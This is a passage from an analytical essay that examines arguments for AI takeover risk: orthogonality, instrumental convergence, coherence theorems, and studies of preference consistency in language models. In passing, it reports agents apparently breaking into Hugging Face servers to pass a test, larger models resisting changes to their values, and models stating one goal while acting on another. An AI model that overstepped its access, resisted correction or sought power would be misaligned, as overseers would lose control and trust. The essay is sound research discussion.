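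| Plan | Judged by today's goal | Judged by each day's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to baking ten cakes a day | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to counting to 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

A machine that judges a change of goal by its current goal keeps that goal, as Häggström expects. A machine that judges the change by the goal it would have afterwards has no reason to protect its current goal, but has a reason to adopt the easiest one available. Southan replies that the paper's argument doesn't depend on what would satisfy an agent most and isn't a prediction about what agents will do. The paper concludes that giving up a goal would not be instrumentally irrational. This weakens the claim that a paperclip machine would keep its goal, but gives no reason to expect the machine to adopt a morally better one.

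Müller and Cannon need a reason of that kind. They told their critics that they assume reflection on goals would not have random results. That is reasonable, but non-random results can still differ from one thinker to another. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much wiser and still prefer different countries, because each preference comes from where the person was born. If they did converge, the cause may be something other than intelligence, such as the social instincts that all people share.

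The best evidence that intelligence and good goals are linked is that reasoning well about morality seems to draw on the same abilities as reasoning well about anything else. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jews whom the Nazis persecuted. The philosopher Peter Railton, who co-wrote *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and points to psychopaths, who have difficulties with both. If he is right, developers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. The paperclip machine would still be possible, but training would be unlikely to produce it.

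Häggström credits Armstrong with a way of describing the possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. In this description, a system's goal changes as the system reflects, until it settles. Under orthogonality, it could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of goals on which it might settle, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have to start the system in what Flint would call the right basin of attraction, so that it settles on a good goal.

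### From possible goals to likely ones

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that orthogonality does not apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. Separating the two would leave a system with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of endlessly many possibilities are relevant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words, far too many to score against a goal. A language model avoids this search by generating plausible continuations directly, and human values help determine what is plausible. Heylighen says that a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

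This is a good argument about how people build AI today, but it doesn't refute a thesis about which agents are possible. A sense of what is relevant also doesn't require good intentions, since a con artist understands very well what matters to people. After language models have learned from text, developers train them further, which changes the continuations the models are likely to produce. The Hugging Face agents' refusal to email a stranger fits Heylighen's account, but the break-in does not.

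Dung thinks reinforcement learning gives some support to orthogonality, because developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a video game score that it collects by going round in circles. But Dung leaves open whether arbitrary rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have. The reward used in training need not become the system's goal, as Langosco's key-collecting system shows.

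Thorstad asks how bad a system's goals would have to be to cause a catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what people want, but it would not cause one. To do so, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or value something else so much that this loss hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have goals this bad. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Under Dung's distinction, this answer is better evidence of what the model understands than of what would guide its actions, particularly since models sometimes state one goal and act on another.

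The argument is valid if "intelligence" always has Bostrom's meaning, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and if that skill extends to nearly every domain, including people and their institutions. A system with that skill could step outside any frame when doing so served its goal, which is enough for it to escape control. It could also think about ethics as well as anyone without adopting new goals as a result.

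With this meaning, though, orthogonality implies only that there is some risk, not that the risk is large. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains orthogonality as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, such as human welfare. Bostrom likewise presents it as a claim about what is logically possible, not about which goals are easy to give a machine. The case for a large risk therefore depends on step 3 of Ngo's argument, the claim that AI systems' goals will by default differ from what people want. To argue from that difference to a catastrophe, a defender also has to show that training could plausibly produce errors as large as the ones Thorstad describes.

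## Which kind of goal leads an AI system to seek power

A system with a terrible goal may do little harm if it never tries to gain the means to pursue it. The last step of Ngo's argument, that AI systems will gain control of humanity's future, therefore requires a reason to expect them to seek those means. The usual reason is instrumental convergence. In the late 2000s, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would want to improve themselves, acquire resources and protect their goals from interference. Bostrom later stated the claim more carefully, saying that some means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases both need electricity, and both must stay switched on to achieve their goals.

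AI systems could also gain power in ways that instrumental convergence doesn't cover. Ngo points out that they might want it for its own sake, or that people might give it to them, for example by letting a program run more and more of the stock market.

### What the argument assumes about the agent

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Ngo thinks the further claim holds only for some agents. Their final goals must be large enough in scale to benefit from power, and they must find the means and pursue them even when this leads to extreme results. In more detail, the argument assumes that:

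- The agent's goal is about what the world will be like in future. A rule such as "never lie" only restricts what the agent does, and it can keep the rule without controlling anything.
- The goal is big enough, or lasts long enough, for power to repay the cost of getting it.
- The agent's plans extend to the means, so that it considers acquiring a second computer as well as using the one it has.

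To see why scale matters, suppose a system writes one report a day and wants to write as many as possible before a deadline. It could spend the first day acquiring a second computer and double its output from then on.

| Days until the deadline | Reports if it just writes | Reports if it gets the computer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 365 | 365 | 728 |

Acquiring a second computer is a waste of time if the system's deadline is tomorrow, but it is the obvious first step if the deadline is a year away. The longer deadline also gives the system much more to lose if someone switches it off.

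A thermostat can keep the same target for years, but it makes no plans, so it doesn't act to secure its power supply. A system that answers one question may plan its answer in detail, but its goal doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. It could still have a reason to take more computing power before it answers, so a short-lived goal weakens the motive to seek power but doesn't remove it. A system that has to keep a company profitable for ten years meets all three conditions. Even then, whether it seeks power depends on what its goal is. Ngo notes that a very capable agent whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek power.

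Programs that play Go and chess consider only the board, and none has tried to close other programs on its computer to free up memory. In an online discussion, one commenter described how a chess program might do this without planning to. Some operating systems close programs when memory runs out. If a chess program happened to search so widely early in a game that it used up the memory, the operating system might close other programs, leaving it more memory and a better chance of winning. Training would then reinforce the wide early search. The program would have gained resources without representing other programs at all, so someone inspecting it for a plan to seize memory would not find one.

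Alex Turner has proved a version of instrumental convergence for simple models of decision-making. He considers agents whose rewards are chosen at random and who care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Most of these agents steer towards situations that keep more final states within reach. Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one final state, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, one of those three will have the highest reward for 75% of agents, and those agents will avoid being switched off. Developers do not choose rewards at random, so the 75% is not an estimate of what real systems will do. Turner still thinks we can learn a lot from the result about the pressures that optimization creates.

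People save money and seek promotion for the sake of other things, but this may be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seems. Ngo warns that evolution also gave people a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about means. Our species took over the planet because many individuals each looked for a slightly better tool or explored slightly further afield, and no one had to plan over centuries.

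### The argument from coherence

A well-known argument holds that advanced AI systems will have goals of the dangerous kind simply because they will be rational. It rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late. The theorem has four axioms:

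- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

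An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ L(ω)*u*(ω), where L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. As Levine states the result, *u* is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

Suppose a delivery robot would rather deliver a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow than lose it. We can set the utility of delivery today at 1 and of losing the parcel at 0. If the robot is indifferent between certain delivery tomorrow and a gamble with an 80% chance of delivery today and a 20% chance of loss, then delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.8. We can now predict every other choice the robot will make among these outcomes. For example, it will choose certain delivery tomorrow over a gamble with a 70% chance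 of delivery today and a 30% chance of loss, because 0.8 is greater than 0.7.

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will lose things it values. Suppose an AI agent has $1,000 and rents a computer in Dublin. It prefers Dublin to Oslo, Oslo to Madrid, and Madrid to Dublin, and it would pay $10 each time to move to a city it prefers.

| Step | Move | Money left |
|---|---|---|
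| 1 | Dublin to Madrid | $990 |
| 2 | Madrid to Oslo | $980 |
| 3 | Oslo to Dublin | $970 |

The agent is back where it started and $30 poorer, although it preferred each new location to the last. After 33 rounds it is in Dublin with $10. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. Someone who charged the agent for each move could take nearly all its money without deceiving it.

According to the argument for AI risk, sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Many people then picture a machine that pursues one aim without limit and protects itself to do so.

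### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah objects that the theorem's conclusion is true of every system, so it is no reason to fear any of them. For any policy, we can define a utility function over whole histories that gives 1 point each time the system does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy maximises this function perfectly. The theorem therefore has the trivial-goal problem described earlier.

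One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches forever. Even if a random number generator controls its motors, its movements maximise some utility function. But the robot will not acquire spare parts or resist being switched off. If it breaks down, its behaviour still maximises a utility function that favours breaking down at that time.

Whether a money pump exploits an agent depends on what the agent cares about. If the agent that rents computers cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has, it has wasted $990. But if it likes moving, it has bought 99 moves at $10 each, and nobody has exploited it. The axioms allow an outcome to be a whole history rather than the state of the world at one moment.

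Shah adds that the danger should be just as great in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly. There, the axioms about probabilities would be unnecessary, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could infer a catastrophe from a consistent ranking. He sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Comparing every pair among 500 outcomes takes 124,750 comparisons, but if the preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the 500 outcomes records them all.

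Shah is still concerned about AI. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, not because a theorem requires it.

Several replies try to connect the axioms to goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between the two. One of the researchers who had earlier published the same construction of a utility function suggests that the connection might lie in compression. Nobody could build a lookup table for every situation, so real systems have to compress their behaviour, and having a goal is one way to do that. But a simple policy can also lack a goal, as the twitching robot shows.

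After the Hugging Face break-in, another critic replied that Shah had missed the point. Developers train AI systems by scoring the results of what they do, and a system that goes in circles scores badly. Training would therefore remove any tendency to make circular trades, which the critic said was why the agents managed to break into Hugging Face instead of being stopped by contradictory preferences. Another participant answered that this is a good argument for a premise that the coherence argument leaves out. The full case needs a reason to think that outcomes matter to the system, and then a reason to think that such a system will seek power. Training may well provide the first reason, but the axioms don't.

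This division of the argument seems right, and the next question is how large in scale an AI system's goals will be. Training on a task rewards results within that task, so the resulting system need not have goals about what happens next year. Ngo thinks that goals learned on small tasks could still grow in scale, as human ambitions did, and that developers will encourage this because they want AI systems that can do jobs like running a company.

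### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he finds that none of the theorems AI safety researchers cite proves the claim they need, that an agent will choose a worse option over an available better one unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses or exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says ignored completeness.

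An agent that has to choose will choose something, even if its preferences are incomplete. Suppose a hospital's AI system has no preference between a new scanner and an extra nurse. If it is indifferent, adding $1,000 to the scanner option should make it prefer that option. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

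A money pump can also exploit incomplete preferences. The hospital's system has the scanner and the $1,000. Someone offers the nurse in exchange for both, and the system accepts because it has no preference either way. Then someone offers the scanner alone in exchange for the nurse, and the system accepts again, which leaves it with the scanner it started with and $1,000 less.

But the system didn't have to accept. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down, which prevents the loss. The system turned down the scanner with $1,000, so it refuses the scanner alone and keeps the nurse. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the scanner to the nurse. He proves that the policy works whenever the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards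 from later choices to earlier ones. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they fail without it.

Incomplete preferences could be useful for safety. A system with a preferential gap between continuing to run and being switched off might not give up anything to influence which happens. John Wentworth argues that such gaps would not last, because systems with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replies that Wentworth considered only agents that judge each trade without regard to what came before.

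The requirement to know the trades in advance seems to be a weakness in practice, since nobody knows every offer they will get. Thornley says that losses from unforeseen trades reflect ignorance, not a defect in the agent's preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, but a company that loses money through its trading agent may replace the agent whatever the reason for the loss.

### Coherence as a pressure

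That thought is close to the most plausible version of the coherence argument, which treats coherence as a tendency, not a logical necessity. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely. She argues, against Shah, that the coherence arguments do give a reason to expect more of it. Levine describes one way this could happen. Agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to.

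It is less clear that an inconsistent agent would want to reform itself. The agent that rents computers loses money, but it also gets three improvements in a row by its own preferences. It has a reason to give the loss more weight than the improvements if it already cares more about its bank balance than about its location. The people who pay its bills have a reason to do so too. The pressure to become consistent therefore seems strongest where somebody measures the agent's performance, and it pushes the agent towards whatever they measure.

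AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's logical point that a coherent system could behave in any way, so even strong pressure towards coherence would not by itself reveal what AI systems will do. Shah's construction shows that the twitching robot is already coherent, but competition gives people a reason to discard it.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

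If there is such a pressure, more capable language models might already have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, changing the order of the options, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They then looked for cycles like the one with Dublin, Oslo and Madrid. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if the answers were chosen by tossing a coin.

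Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also described situations with different probabilities of leading to good or bad results. The larger the model, the more it valued a situation according to its likely results, but this effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. This is evidence that the models value some things as means to an end, which instrumental convergence requires.

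The models tended to favour outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this tendency did not change with size. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed in future, but Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

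All of these tests rely on what models say they prefer. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps. For example, a model that would rather save a forest than receive some other benefit should not switch to the other benefit when the forest gets bigger. They had models choose between every step and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed for a ladder and an alternative if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved.

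On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Here are the pass rates for models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped the GPT models a great deal, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. Within the GPT family, the middle-sized model did best. Models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time when comparing them directly, so the failures do not come from misunderstanding the ladders.

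A single small dip in seven steps counts as a failure on this test, although most of the curves rose overall. But a model that ignored the ladder and always gave the same answer would pass. This may have benefited Opus 4.6, since its choices changed little from step to step. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of these cycles came from models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position, and leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. With tasks from various occupations, the same correction left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the uncorrected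 figures, because choosing by position is incoherent too. But a bias towards option A is a flaw in how a model answers, and a model could lose it without acquiring firmer values.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found highly transitive choices, this time about money. Every model they studied preferred more to less. But the models' choices depended on economically irrelevant features too, so a model can be consistent about the content of its options and still respond to how they are presented.

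### Consistent failures and random ones

An AI system that seeks power has to keep at it over a long series of actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess". They ran each model on the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

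This share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

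Their measure can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is bias and 0.10 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.06 is variance. The larger model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small model. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* complains that the paper switches between this technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. In the discussion of that post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that they had not studied other kinds of coherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models would also fit some of the results.

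The experiments also used tasks with a known right answer, so they measured how models miss a target that people set. A system with a goal of its own could pursue it consistently but by unpredictable routes, like a burglar who tries a different window every night. Its actions would have high variance even though its goal stayed the same.

In these studies, more capable models usually make more consistent choices between simple options, but the trend is weaker or absent in harder tests. All the models tested are now behind the leading ones.

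Consistency does not make a goal dangerous. One of the strongest preferences Wang and colleagues found was for questions that invite abstract reflection over questions people had asked on Quora. With free time and an internet connection, Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A model could hold such preferences with perfect consistency and have little use for power. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had only a test to pass. If they broke in to pass it, a small goal was enough to make them take access nobody had given them, because their plans extended to another company's servers.

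### Which definitions support which steps

The definitions of an agent differ in how much they contribute to each step of Ngo's argument. For each definition, the table shows what one could infer about a system that meets it. The last row treats maximising expected utility as a definition too.

| An agent is a system that ... | Step 1: much more intelligent than people | Step 2: pursues large, long-term goals | Step 3: its goals differ from ours | Step 4: gains control |
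|---|---|---|---|---|
| is best predicted by a goal | No | Partly: it has a goal, perhaps a small one | Partly: several goals may predict equally well | No: the prediction may fail in new situations |
| would act differently if its actions had different effects | Partly: adapting well takes knowledge of causes | Partly: its goal may be small | Partly: experiments can separate its ends from its means | Partly: it may find another route when people block one, if it adapts without retraining |
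| reaches a small target from many starting points | Partly, if it copes with many kinds of disturbance | Partly: a target may be a ball at the bottom of a valley | Partly: it may reach a target nobody wanted | Partly: it is hard to stop, if attempts to stop it are among those disturbances |
| searches for plans that serve an objective inside it | Partly: planning is one part of intelligence | Yes, if the objective is large and lasting | Partly: the objective can differ from the one in training | Yes, if its plans extend to gaining power |
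| maintains itself | No | Partly: survival is a lasting goal | Partly: its standards are its own | Partly: it protects itself but need not expand |
| maximises expected utility | No | No: every policy maximises something | No | No, unless its utility depends on the future state of the world |

The definition in the fourth row supports the argument most, particularly if one adds Ngo's six traits, which include the scale of a system's goals. It is also the hardest to establish, because researchers have to find the objective inside the system. The prediction-based definition is much easier to satisfy, and most people would probably agree that today's AI agents meet it. One could easily make the mistake of using the easy definition of "agent" to show that AI agents exist and the demanding one to show that they will seek power. Müller and Cannon accused the argument of making the same mistake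 with "intelligence". Shah's restatement in terms of optimizing systems avoids the problem by using one definition throughout, but it requires a separate argument that people will build systems whose targets are both harmful and hard to change.
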